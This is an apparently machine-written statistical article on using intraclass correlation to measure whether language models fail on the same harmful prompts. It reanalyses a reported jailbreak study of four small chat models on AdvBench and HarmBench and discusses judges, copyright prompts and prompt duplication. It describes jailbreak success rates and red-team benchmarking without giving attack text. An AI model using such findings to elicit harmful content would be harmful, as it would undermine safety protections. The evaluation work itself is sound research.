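# Intraclass correlation as a measure of prompt difficulty and model-specific failure on safety benchmarks

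## What intraclass correlation measures on a grid of prompts and models

The intraclass correlation measures how closely members of the same group resemble each other. In its simplest form, it is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Psychologists, geneticists and medical researchers have long used it, mostly on relatives and panels of raters. Safety researchers can also compute it when they test several language models on the same harmful prompts. Each prompt is then a group, the models' results on that prompt are its members, and the statistic measures the extent to which the models fail on the same prompts.

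If four chat models each produce the forbidden content on 75% of the prompts in a benchmark, those percentages don't show whether the models fail on the same prompts. They may all fail on the same ones, so that a prompt one model refuses is refused by all. They may fail independently, in which case all four fail on about 32% of prompts (0.75 to the fourth power) and none fail on about 0.4%. Or each model may refuse a different quarter of the prompts, so that every prompt gets the forbidden content from exactly three models.

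A success grid separates the cases. It is a table with one row per prompt and one column per model, in which a judge marks each cell 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model. The average of a column is that model's attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the model gave the requested harmful content, according to the judge. The average of a row is the share of models on which that prompt succeeds, and the average of all the cells is the base rate.

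An attack success rate averages one model's column of the grid, so it doesn't show which prompts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more broadly that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things and if the prompts and the judge measure those things validly. In one published comparison they cite, one method got credit for a prompt if any of 392 responses succeeded, while its rival had only one response. Likewise, a 1 in a success grid has to mean the same thing in every column. They also ran 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 chat models and found that the average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 across most sampling settings, while the distribution of success across prompts changed considerably. Even for one model, then, similar average rates can come from different patterns of success across prompts.

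The one-way intraclass correlation, ICC(1), summarizes the pattern across models in one number. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an ICC(1) for four models of 0.25 on AdvBench and 0.53 on HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful prompts. Interpreting these values requires understanding the statistical model behind them, which is much older than this application.

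### From brothers to raters

Fisher (1925), in the textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, explained intraclass correlation with pairs of brothers. An ordinary correlation between brothers' heights requires two classes, say elder and younger, each with its own mean and standard deviation. If nobody recorded which brother was the elder, or the distinction is irrelevant, one can instead pool all the brothers, use a common mean and standard deviation, and enter each pair in the correlation table twice, once in each order. The result is called "intraclass" because it is a correlation within a single class.

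The method becomes laborious with larger groups. Three brothers make three pairs and six entries, while 26 leaves from one tree make 650 entries. Fisher credits J. Arthur Harris with a shortcut that requires only the distribution of all the observations and the distribution of the group means. Fisher then recast the subject as an analysis of variance. If each observation is the sum of a part that the group shares, with variance A, and a part of its own, with variance B, then the correlation between two members of a group is A/(A+B), the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part.

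Later work applied the coefficient to raters instead of brothers. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) set out six forms of the coefficient for studies in which k judges each score a number of targets. They complained that the forms can give quite different results on the same data and that researchers often fail to report which one they used. In *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, McGraw and Wong (1996) reviewed the forms again and discussed the statistical inferences one can draw from them. They used the name ICC(1) for the form that Shrout and Fleiss called ICC(1,1).

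In AI evaluation, too, the coefficient is commonly used to check raters. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes it among the measures of whether a language model that grades texts agrees with human graders. On a success grid, the prompts are the targets and the models under attack take the place of the raters, with each result counting as a rating of how dangerous the prompt is.

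Someone testing a panel of raters wants a high coefficient, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that people often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as a sign of good reliability. Those labels don't apply to attacks. A value of 0.9 on a grid of attack successes would mean that the models share nearly all their weak spots, which doesn't make the measurement good or bad. Benchmark designers usually use the same grid to compare models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, reliability is the share of variance that lies between models, because a leaderboard exists to tell models apart. In ICC(1) with prompts as groups, differences between models instead add to the variance within each prompt, which lowers the coefficient.

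### The one-way model

Write yᵢⱼ for the result of model j on prompt i. The one-way model is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the amount by which prompt i succeeds more or less often than average, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. Both aᵢ and eᵢⱼ are random with mean zero, and they are independent of each other. The variance of a is the between-prompt variance and the variance of e is the within-prompt variance. Then

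ICC(1) = var(a) / (var(a) + var(e))

"Everything else" includes the model main effect, which is how much easier or harder a model is to break on average over all prompts. It also includes the prompt-by-model interaction, a stable tendency of a particular model to fail on particular prompts beyond what the model's average and the prompts' averages would predict. Run noise, the difference between repeated attempts with the same prompt and model, and the judge's mistakes also fall under it. The one-way model cannot separate these sources, as Shrout and Fleiss point out for raters. A low ICC(1) therefore shows only that most of the variance is not shared by prompt, not that the models fail in their own ways.

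ICC(1) is also the correlation to expect between two models' results on the same prompt, if the prompts are drawn at random and two models are drawn at random for each prompt. The two results share only aᵢ, so their covariance is var(a). Each result has variance var(a) + var(e), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives ICC(1).

For results that can only be 0 or 1, the intraclass correlation has a more concrete reading. *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation* gives the standard formula for two yes-or-no measurements of the same thing. If the base rate is p and the intraclass correlation is ρ, both results are 1 with probability p² + ρp(1−p). Dividing by p gives the probability that a prompt breaks a second model if it broke the first, which is p + ρ(1−p). Similarly, the probability that a prompt breaks the second model if the first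 withstood it is p(1−ρ). The intraclass correlation is the difference between these two probabilities. With a base rate of 0.75 and an intraclass correlation of 0.25, a prompt that broke the first model breaks the second 81% of the time, and a prompt that the first model withstood breaks the second 56% of the time, a difference of 25 percentage points.

### Computing it from the grid

Nobody observes var(a) and var(e) directly, so one estimates them from two mean squares. Let the grid have n prompts and k models.

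The between-prompt mean square, MSB, is the sum of squared distances between each row mean and the grand mean, multiplied by k and divided by n−1. The within-prompt mean square, MSW, is the sum of squared distances between each cell and its row mean, divided by n(k−1).

Distances within a row contain no trace of aᵢ, which is the same for the whole row, so MSW estimates var(e). Row means do contain it. A row mean consists of μ, aᵢ and the average of k error terms, so its variance is var(a) + var(e)/k. Multiplied by k, this becomes k·var(a) + var(e), and that is what MSB estimates. Hence (MSB − MSW)/k estimates var(a). Putting both estimates into the definition and clearing the k gives

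ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k−1)·MSW)

An invented grid of six prompts and three models shows the steps.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | base rate 1/2 |

Four of the row means lie 1/2 from the grand mean and two lie 1/6 from it. The squared distances add up to 4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/36 = 1.056. Multiplying by three models gives 3.167, and dividing by n−1 = 5 gives MSB = 0.633. Inside the rows, prompts 1, 2, 5 and 6 have no variation at all. Prompts 3 and 4 contribute 2/3 each, for a total of 1.333, and dividing by n(k−1) = 12 gives MSW = 0.111. The estimate is then

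(0.633 − 0.111) / (0.633 + 2 × 0.111) = 0.522 / 0.856 = 0.61

Six prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. Shrout and Fleiss give a confidence interval based on the ratio MSB/MSW, which is 5.7 here, and the 95% interval for this grid runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The interval also assumes normally distributed data, but these data are zeros and ones. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that the estimator is slightly too low on average, though this bias matters little on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts.

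The calculation used only the row totals because ICC(1) treats the models as interchangeable. Shuffling the zeros and ones within any row, so that a different model fails prompt 4, leaves ICC(1) at 0.61.

It also shows what changes the statistic. Each grid in the next table has six prompts, three models and nine successes, so the base rate is always 50%. One can also arrange the cells so that every model has an attack success rate of 50%.

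| Models broken by each of the six prompts | MSB | MSW | ICC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

The intraclass correlation is 1 only if each prompt makes all the models fail or none of them. It is near 0 when the number of failures per prompt varies about as much as it would if the models failed independently of each other, and negative when that number varies less.

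The lowest possible ICC(1) is −1/(k−1), which is −0.5 for three models. It occurs when every prompt breaks the same number of models, because MSB is then zero. The four chat models that each held firm on a different quarter of the prompts are at the minimum for k = 4, which is −1/3. Fisher found the same value in card games, where a hand has a fixed size and more cards in one of the four suits must mean fewer in the others. He argued that a real negative correlation needs a constraint like this. Leaves on a tree have no such constraint, since a tree can always grow another leaf, so their correlation cannot be negative in the population. Liljequist and colleagues accordingly treat a negative ICC(1) as an unlucky estimate, most likely when the number of targets is small.

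This is probably right for a success grid when the prompts were chosen without looking at the results. It would be wrong for a benchmark whose builders kept only the prompts on which some of the models they tried succeeded and others failed. That filter removes the rows of all ones and all zeros and makes the row totals more similar, which lowers ICC(1) for a reason unrelated to luck.

### Forms that give the models their own term

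In the one-way model each target could have its own fresh set of raters. Shrout and Fleiss call this Case 1. Nearly every success grid breaks with it, because the same few models face every prompt. One can then estimate how easy each model is to break on average and take that out of the error term. The two-way model does so:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + mⱼ + vᵢⱼ

The new term mⱼ is the model main effect, and vᵢⱼ is the residual, which combines interaction and noise. ICC(2,1) measures agreement. Its denominator includes the variance of m, so it falls when some models are much weaker than others. ICC(3,1) measures consistency and leaves that variance out, so it stays high as long as the prompts keep their order and spacing from model to model, even if the models' averages differ widely.

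On the invented grid, where models A, B and C fail on four, three and two prompts, ICC(2,1) is 0.62 and ICC(3,1) is 0.64, both close to the one-way ICC(1) of 0.61. If prompt 4 broke model C instead of model A, all three models would have an attack success rate of 50%, and C would fail on a prompt that the others withstand. ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, would drop to 0.56, and ICC(2,1), which measures agreement, would drop to 0.60. ICC(1) would stay the same because each prompt would still break the same number of models.

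The gap can be much larger. From four judges' scores for six targets, Shrout and Fleiss got 0.17 for ICC(1,1), 0.29 for ICC(2,1) and 0.71 for ICC(3,1). The results differ because the judges ranked the targets in much the same way but used different parts of the scale. The handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the scores with the judges' averages, which range from 2.5 for the harshest to 7.67 for the most generous. Shrout and Fleiss warn that applying the one-way form to a design like this underestimates the true correlation.

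Liljequist and colleagues work out what ICC(1) estimates in such a case. With k raters it is approximately

(var(a) − var(m)/k) / (var(a) + var(m) + var(v) − var(m)/k)

They conclude that the one-way form, ICC(1), is invalid and misleading when raters differ systematically, and they recommend computing all three coefficients and comparing them. ICC(1) seems less of a problem for success grids, because it differs from the agreement coefficient only by the correction var(m)/k, which shrinks as models are added. If prompts contribute a variance of 0.09, models 0.03 and the remainder 0.06, the agreement coefficient is 0.50 and ICC(1) with four models is about 0.48. Shrout and Fleiss's example is an extreme case, with twice as much variance between judges as between targets. ICC(1) does little harm when the models have similar attack success rates, but the two-way forms are the ones to report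 when one model breaks on 20% of prompts and another on 90%.

None of this separates the interaction from the noise, because with one attempt per cell vᵢⱼ contains both. Stanford AIMS Lab calls them perfectly confounded, and separating them takes repeated attempts with the same prompt and model. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models must reconstruct programs from experiments on the programs' behavior, uses the consistency form to measure whether 12 models, at one run each, find the same targets difficult. In three of its game environments the coefficient is 0.20 or less. The paper attributes these low values to run-to-run noise, which was also high when a single model repeated the task, although low values could also arise if each model had its own strengths.

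The last form, ICC(1,k), estimates how well the prompts' average success over k models would correlate with their average over k other models from the same population. Its formula is (MSB − MSW)/MSB. On the invented grid it is 0.82, compared with 0.61 for single models. Averages are always more reliable than single ratings if the single ratings correlate positively, and with enough raters almost any panel's average looks reliable. Shrout and Fleiss cite a study of interpersonal warmth in which the mean over 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, while a single observer's reliability, which the study did not report, was below 0.30. Similarly, results from 30 models could rank a benchmark's prompts reliably by difficulty and still be a poor guide to which prompts a thirty-first model will fail. The single-model form is therefore the appropriate one for measuring whether models share their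 failures.

### What the model takes for granted

The one-way model treats the prompts as a random sample from some population of prompts, and var(a) is the variance in that population. Benchmark prompts are rarely drawn at random. People write them or select them by topic, so the result describes the sort of prompts those people would write or select. The one-way model also treats the models being tested as a random sample, any of which could stand in any column. If a research team tests four chat models it had at hand, it is hard to say what population they represent.

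The errors must also be independent, meaning that once a prompt's overall tendency is known, one model's result on it should tell us nothing more about another's. Two models with the same ancestor or similar safety training could easily violate this by sharing a weakness that the other models lack. The shared weakness is then partly counted as a property of the prompt, which makes ICC(1) higher than it would be for unrelated models.

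Finally, the one-way model requires the within-prompt variance, var(e), to be the same for every prompt. Zero-one results generally don't meet this requirement because their variance depends on their average. A result that is 1 with probability P has variance P(1−P), which, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, is largest near P = 0.5 and vanishes toward the extremes. A prompt that half of all models fail on has a within-prompt variance of 0.25, one that nine in ten fail on has 0.09, and one that every model fails on has 0. MSW estimates the mean of these unequal variances, which is a valid quantity but may not match the variance of any actual prompt.

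Chance in single yes-or-no results also lowers the ICC, so a value below 1 does not by itself show model-specific failure. Suppose all the models are identical, half the prompts succeed on each model with probability 0.9, and the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The between-prompt variance is 0.16 and the within-prompt variance is 0.09, so ICC(1) is 0.64. The remaining 0.36 is due to chance, since the models do not differ.

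The coefficient itself survives the move to zeros and ones better than its assumptions do. Breen and Ermisch (2020), in *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation*, show that for 0/1 data it is equivalent to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance, so that one can defend it without any appeal to normal distributions. In the grid's terms, let D be the share of cases in which two models get different results on the same prompt, averaged over all pairs of models. Then, for a large number of prompts,

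ICC(1) = 1 − D / (2p(1−p))

where 2p(1−p) is the disagreement to expect if results fell at random. (On the invented grid this gives 0.56 rather than 0.61; the difference comes from dividing by n−1 in MSB, and it disappears as prompts accumulate.)

In this form, the coefficient depends on the base rate as well as on how often models disagree. If two models disagree on 20% of prompts, the intraclass correlation is 0.60 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.38 at 0.2, and −0.11 at 0.9. Breen and Ermisch conclude that comparing the coefficient between groups is invalid for categorical outcomes, and they would compare the disagreement itself. For medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating the coefficient separately in each arm because it depends on how common the outcome is. The same problem arises with two benchmarks that have different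 base rates, and reporting D and p next to ICC(1) would let readers see which of them causes a gap. The coefficient also changes on the log-odds scale, which logistic models use for difficulty and robustness. For whether British siblings hold a university degree, Breen and Ermisch got 0.38 from the zeros and ones and 0.54 from a logistic model of the same 226 pairs.

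## Four chat models on AdvBench and HarmBench

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* reports ICC(1) values of 0.25 and 0.53 from a test of one automated attack on four small chat models. The attack had succeeded at similar rates on all four, and the researchers wanted to know whether it succeeded on the same prompts. Readers can use the summary figures to work out how many prompts jailbroke none, some or all of the models, then repeat the calculations and try other interpretations of the data.

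The models are Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. All are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, and with 3 to 7 billion parameters they are small by current standards. One success grid has 520 rows for the prompts of AdvBench, and the other has 320 rows for the text prompts in HarmBench's test set. Each cell holds one final result. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged every response, and a cell got a 1 only if both called the response harmful. (They disagreed on about one response in seven, and those cells got a 0.)

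On AdvBench, the attack success rate ranged from 71.7% for Llama 2 to 78.7% for Vicuna, with a base rate of 74.7%. On HarmBench, it ranged from 37.5% for Qwen3 to 50.0% for Llama 3.2, with a base rate of 45.7%. For three rival attacks in the same paper, the gap between the easiest and hardest models to attack was much wider, at 19 to 36 percentage points.

The researchers interpret the two benchmarks in opposite ways. On AdvBench, all four models failed on 43.5% of prompts, and none failed on 4.6%. If the models had failed independently at the base rate, these shares would have been 31.1% and 0.4%, so the models share more failures than chance would produce. But the ICC(1) of 0.25 means that differences between prompts account for only a quarter of the variance. The researchers conclude that the models' similar failure rates are partly a coincidence, since each model fails on about three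 quarters of the prompts but the failed prompts differ from model to model.

On HarmBench, 21.2% of prompts broke all four models and 36.2% broke none. If the models failed independently, the expected figures would be 4.4% and 8.7%. The ICC(1) was 0.53, and the researchers call one model's result "a moderately reliable proxy for the prompt's latent difficulty". They also suggest that the lower base rate may come from the large group of prompts that none of the four will complete, rather than from the models being more robust on HarmBench on average.

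### From percentages to counts

The four models' success rates on AdvBench correspond to 409, 373, 378 and 393 successes out of 520 prompts, or 1,553 in total. Of the 520 prompts, 226 succeeded against all four models, which accounts for 904 successes, and 24 succeeded against none. Each of the other 270 succeeded against one, two or three models, and together they account for the remaining 649 successes. Several splits give that total, but only one also reproduces the paper's chi-squared statistic of 290. For HarmBench, the same steps leave three possible splits, and only one of them gives an ICC(1) of 0.53.

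| Number of models broken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts | 24 | 41 | 79 | 150 | 226 |
| Expected if models fail independently | 2 | 25 | 112 | 219 | 162 |
| HarmBench prompts | 116 | 25 | 45 | 66 | 68 |
| Expected if models fail independently | 28 | 94 | 118 | 66 | 14 |

The analysis of variance needs nothing more than these counts. In a grid with four columns, a row with one or three successes adds 3/4 to the within-prompt sum of squares, a row with two adds 1, and the other rows add nothing. For AdvBench the sum is 0.75 × 191 + 79 = 222.25. Dividing by 520 × 3 gives MSW = 0.142. The squared distances of the row means from the grand mean, multiplied by four, add up to 171.2, and dividing by 519 gives MSB = 0.330. Then

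ICC(1) = (0.330 − 0.142) / (0.330 + 3 × 0.142) = 0.25

For HarmBench the two sums are 113.25 and 204.4, which give MSW = 0.118 and MSB = 0.641, so

ICC(1) = (0.641 − 0.118) / (0.641 + 3 × 0.118) = 0.53

Both published values are therefore correct. (The check is weaker for HarmBench, where the published value helped to select the counts.)

The counts show that on AdvBench, as in the earlier example, a prompt breaks a second model 81% of the time if it broke the first and 56% of the time if it didn't. On HarmBench the figures are 74% and 22%. One model withstanding a prompt is therefore good evidence about the other three on HarmBench, but much weaker evidence on AdvBench, where the others still fail more often than not.

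ICC(1,4), the version for averages over all four models, is about 0.57 for AdvBench and 0.82 for HarmBench. AdvBench would need about 12 models to reach 0.8. So four models are probably enough to rank HarmBench's prompts by how often they succeed, but too few to rank AdvBench's.

The counts also support the idea of a floor, more strongly than the paper does. Excluding the prompts on which the attack failed against every model, it succeeded in 78% of the remaining cells on AdvBench and 72% on HarmBench. This narrows the gap in the base rate from 29 points to 7.

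The floor also accounts for HarmBench's higher ICC(1). Dropping the rows of zeros from both grids lowers the coefficient to 0.12 on AdvBench and 0.09 on HarmBench. These low values mean little in themselves, because removing rows according to their results distorts the statistic, but the same cut eliminates HarmBench's lead. HarmBench's prompts look more consistent across models because 116 of them never succeeded. On the other 204, the models agree no better than they do on the remaining AdvBench prompts.

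### "Prompt rather than model"

The paper describes roughly half of the HarmBench variance as "attributable to the prompt rather than the model" and labels the within-prompt variance as model-specific. The one-way model can't support that label, because its error term includes everything that varies within a prompt. A two-way analysis can at least separate out the model main effect, and it requires only the counts and the four models' published success rates.

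| Share of variance | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 24.8% | 52.7% |
| Model main effect | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Interaction and noise | 74.8% | 46.1% |

Hardly any of the variance comes from some models being easier to break than others. On HarmBench, the highest and lowest rates are 12.5 points apart, but the four rates have a standard deviation of about 0.058. Squaring this gives a variance of 0.0034, compared with a total variance of about 0.25 across the cells.

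The model main effect's share of the variance is small partly because of the attack used. For the rival attacks, a rough calculation from their success rates gives a share of 4% to 15%. The paper reports prompt-by-prompt figures only for its own attack, so it doesn't show whether, under the rival attacks, HarmBench would also be more consistent across models than AdvBench.

Nearly all of the within-prompt variance is therefore interaction and noise, which can't be separated with one result per cell. If it is mostly interaction, each model has its own weak spots, and repeated testing would find the same ones. If it is mostly noise, the models may hardly differ. Some of it must be noise, because the models sampled their responses at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to 50 plain AdvBench requests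 on one attempt each, but gave at least one harmful answer to half of them over 100 attempts, according to a language-model judge.

Noise alone could produce results close to those on AdvBench, even if the four models were interchangeable, with each prompt equally likely to succeed on all of them and every result a separate draw. If the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with AdvBench's base rate and ICC(1), about 20 prompts should break no model, 48 one, 84 two, 136 three and 232 all four. The real counts are 24, 41, 79, 150 and 226, which is within the range of chance (chi-squared 3.8 with two degrees of freedom).

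This doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable, because row totals don't show which model failed, and a grid full of stable individual weaknesses could have the same totals. But it does weaken the claim about coincidence. If each model had its own three quarters of the prompts, it would be a coincidence that these sets were so nearly equal in size. Interchangeable models with noisy results would have similar rates and a low ICC(1) without any coincidence. The actual rates vary slightly more than chance would usually produce, so the models probably aren't identical, but the model main effect accounts for less than half a percent of the variance.

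### Kappa and chi-squared

To support each ICC(1), the paper also reports the mean of Cohen's kappa over the six pairs of models. This mean is 0.25 on AdvBench and 0.53 on HarmBench, the same values as ICC(1). The match is expected, so it adds no support for the ICC(1) values.

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, distinguish several versions of kappa that differ only in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of positive answers, while the intraclass kappa uses the average of the two rates for both raters. The two kappas are equal when the raters have the same rate. The intraclass kappa, averaged over all the models, is the form of ICC(1) that Breen and Ermisch derived for zeros and ones.

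On AdvBench, two models disagree on an average of 28.5% of prompts, compared with 37.8% expected by chance, so the intraclass version of kappa is 1 − 28.5/37.8 = 0.25. On HarmBench they disagree on 23.6%, compared with 49.6% by chance, which gives 0.52 or 0.53 depending on whether the divisor is n or n − 1. Cohen's version raises the chance figure by half the squared difference between the two models' success rates. Even for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 on HarmBench, whose rates are 12.5 points apart, the increase is only 0.8 of a percentage point. With success rates this similar, mean kappa must be within about 0.01 of ICC(1), whatever the models do on individual prompts.

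Raw disagreement differs by only five points between the benchmarks, so a good part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.53 reflects their different base rates.

The third statistic comes from a chi-squared test. The test takes the squared difference between each count in the first table and the count expected under independence, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The paper reports 290 for AdvBench (p < 10⁻⁶⁰) and 584 for HarmBench (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰).

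The 24 prompts that broke no model, where independence predicts 2.1, contribute about 223 of AdvBench's chi-squared statistic of 290. Chi-squared is unreliable when an expected count is that small, and the usual advice is to merge the cell with its neighbor. Merging the prompts that broke no model with those that broke one gives 65 prompts where independence predicts 27. The statistic then drops to about 109, with a p-value around 10⁻²⁴. Independence is still untenable, but the evidence against it is much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ would suggest.

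The test only tells us whether the between-prompt variance is zero, not how much the models share, and with enough prompts even a trivial variance would be significant. A better comparison is the ratio of the variance of the row totals to the variance that independent failures would produce, which is 1.74 on AdvBench and 2.58 on HarmBench. This ratio is approximately 1 + 3 × ICC(1), so it too restates the coefficient.

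### How far the numbers can be trusted

The paper gives confidence intervals for its attack success rates but not for ICC(1). A standard formula that assumes normally distributed scores gives standard errors over prompts of about 0.02 for AdvBench and 0.03 for HarmBench. The scores are all zeros or ones, and a calculation from the actual counts that allows for this gives about 0.03 for both, so the approximate 95% intervals are 0.19 to 0.30 for AdvBench and 0.47 to 0.59 for HarmBench. New samples of the same two kinds of prompts would very probably also show a higher ICC(1) for HarmBench.

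These standard errors don't account for the choice of models, which may well matter more. ICC(1) here is in effect an average over six pairs of models, and replacing one model changes three of them. Estimating this uncertainty would require the full grid, because the row totals don't show which pairs agree. Even with the full grid, four models are very few to estimate it from.

Three of the four models are also related. Two are Llama models from Meta, and Vicuna began as a fine-tuned version of the first Llama, according to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested 33 models and found that attack success was very similar within model families and varied greatly between them. Any weaknesses the three related models share would raise ICC(1) on both benchmarks, though not necessarily equally.

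Treating the models as fixed avoids the problem, and *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* also allows this choice for raters. But the result then describes only these four models and loses most of its interest, since the researchers want to draw conclusions about the benchmarks. Small models released between 2023 and 2025 are a narrow basis for that in any case. Stanford AIMS Lab's *helm harmbench*, which collects results from 81 models that received HarmBench's requests directly, without an attack, lists the benchmark as saturated.

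### What HarmBench's floor may consist of

The researchers suggest, as one plausible interpretation, that HarmBench contains a concentrated group of "uniformly resistant behaviors". The counts fit the idea of a separate group. A beta distribution with HarmBench's base rate and ICC(1) would give about 49 prompts that break exactly one model and 45 that break exactly three, but the actual counts are 25 and 66. HarmBench's prompts therefore seem to split into a block that breaks no models and a set that mostly succeeds, rather than lying along a smooth range from easy to hard as AdvBench's do.

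It is less clear whether that block consists of resistant prompts, because "difficulty" in a success grid means only that the judge seldom recorded a success. A model may have refused, tried but lacked the ability, or done exactly what the prompt asked and produced something the judge didn't consider harmful.

HarmBench's composition makes the last two possibilities serious. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 400 text prompts: 200 standard ones modeled on collections such as AdvBench, 100 that ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics or pages of books, and 100 that supply a passage of context and make a request about it. They set aside a fifth of each type for validation. The remaining test set has 160 standard, 80 copyright and 80 contextual prompts, which matches the 320 rows of the grid, so a quarter of the grid is about copyright.

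Mazeika and colleagues used a program to check whether responses to the copyright prompts contained the original passage. They didn't use a language model as the judge because an attempt to reproduce a text is hard to tell from a new text in the same style. Small models almost never reproduce the passage. Across 16 test methods, including simply asking, Llama 2 7B Chat never exceeded 3.2% on copyright prompts and a slightly later version of Vicuna 7B never exceeded 2%, though Vicuna reached 90% on standard prompts. Success was more common among the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that small models are incapable of reproducing the passages.

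The judges in the four-model study applied a different standard. They were instructed to assess whether a response could enable physical harm, illegal activities, weapons or other genuinely harmful outcomes, and to mark off-topic or nonsensical answers as safe. A small model that tries to recite a novel will probably produce an imitation, which a judge with these instructions could easily mark safe. The judge might even mark the real text safe. The same would happen for every model, so the prompt would end up in the floor even though no model resisted the request.

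This is a conjecture. One could object that copyright infringement is illegal, so a judge might call any attempt harmful, although both judges would have to do so. But the possible effect is large. If all 80 copyright prompts are among the 116 that broke no model, the other 240 have a base rate of 61% and an ICC(1) of 0.34, and about two thirds of the gap between the benchmarks would disappear. The effect would be smaller if some copyright prompts succeeded.

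The contextual prompts are harder to place in the grid. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with no attack, these prompts had an average success rate of 46% over their models, against 24% for standard prompts. If the four models saw the context, the contextual prompts are probably mostly among those that broke three or four models. If the models or the judges received a request without the passage it refers to, the answers would tend to be vague and the judges would tend to call them safe. Either way, a benchmark that combines three kinds of prompt with different success rates will have more between-prompt variance than a benchmark with one kind. This extra variance is a real property of HarmBench, but it comes from differences between categories and needn't mean that some harmful requests are intrinsically harder to get answered than others.

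A model's inability to answer could also affect results on the standard prompts. HarmBench's own rules count a clear attempt as a success, even if the code it contains has errors, to separate a model's abilities from its safety training. But the judges in the four-model study required "actionable harmful information, even partially", so a model with 3 billion parameters might agree to a technical request and still write something too generic to meet that requirement. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tries to prevent this through its choice of prompts, which were checked to be distinct from one another, refused by leading models, and answerable by a moderately capable model.

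The copyright question would be easy to settle with the full grid. HarmBench labels every prompt by category, so one could count how many of the 116 prompts are about copyright and recompute ICC(1) within each category.

### Repetition in AdvBench

AdvBench's prompts have the opposite weakness of being too similar. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then showed a language model five of them at a time and asked for ten more in each round. Generating prompts this way tends to produce repetitive ones.

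Several groups have since noticed the repetition. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 prompts, 4.6% of the total, that are slight variations of one question about building a bomb. Mazeika and colleagues removed prompts with the same meaning, partly by hand, and were left with 58 distinct behaviors out of 520. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Nguyen and colleagues, like others before them, used a subset of 50 to avoid duplicates.

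*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between all pairs of prompts. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-identical partner, and at 0.99 over 11% did. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold.

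Copying every prompt ten times would leave ICC(1) practically unchanged, because the proportions of easy and hard prompts would stay the same. But it would make the standard error far too small, since the copies aren't independent evidence. If AdvBench contained only 58 independent prompts, the standard error would be roughly 0.08 instead of 0.03, and the gap to HarmBench would still be about three standard errors wide. Duplication would distort the p-value of the chi-squared test more, since that test also assumes independent prompts.

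Similarity in a broader sense could lower the coefficient itself. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that the same amount of measurement error reduces reliability more when patients resemble each other, so reliability can be low in a homogeneous population even if the raters are no worse. If most of AdvBench's prompts are the same sort of blunt request, their average success will vary little, and ICC(1) will be low. The researchers would then be wrong to call AdvBench's failures "more model-idiosyncratic", because the low coefficient would come from the uniformity of the prompts. This is also a conjecture, since the near-duplicates could just as well cluster at both extremes, which would raise the coefficient.

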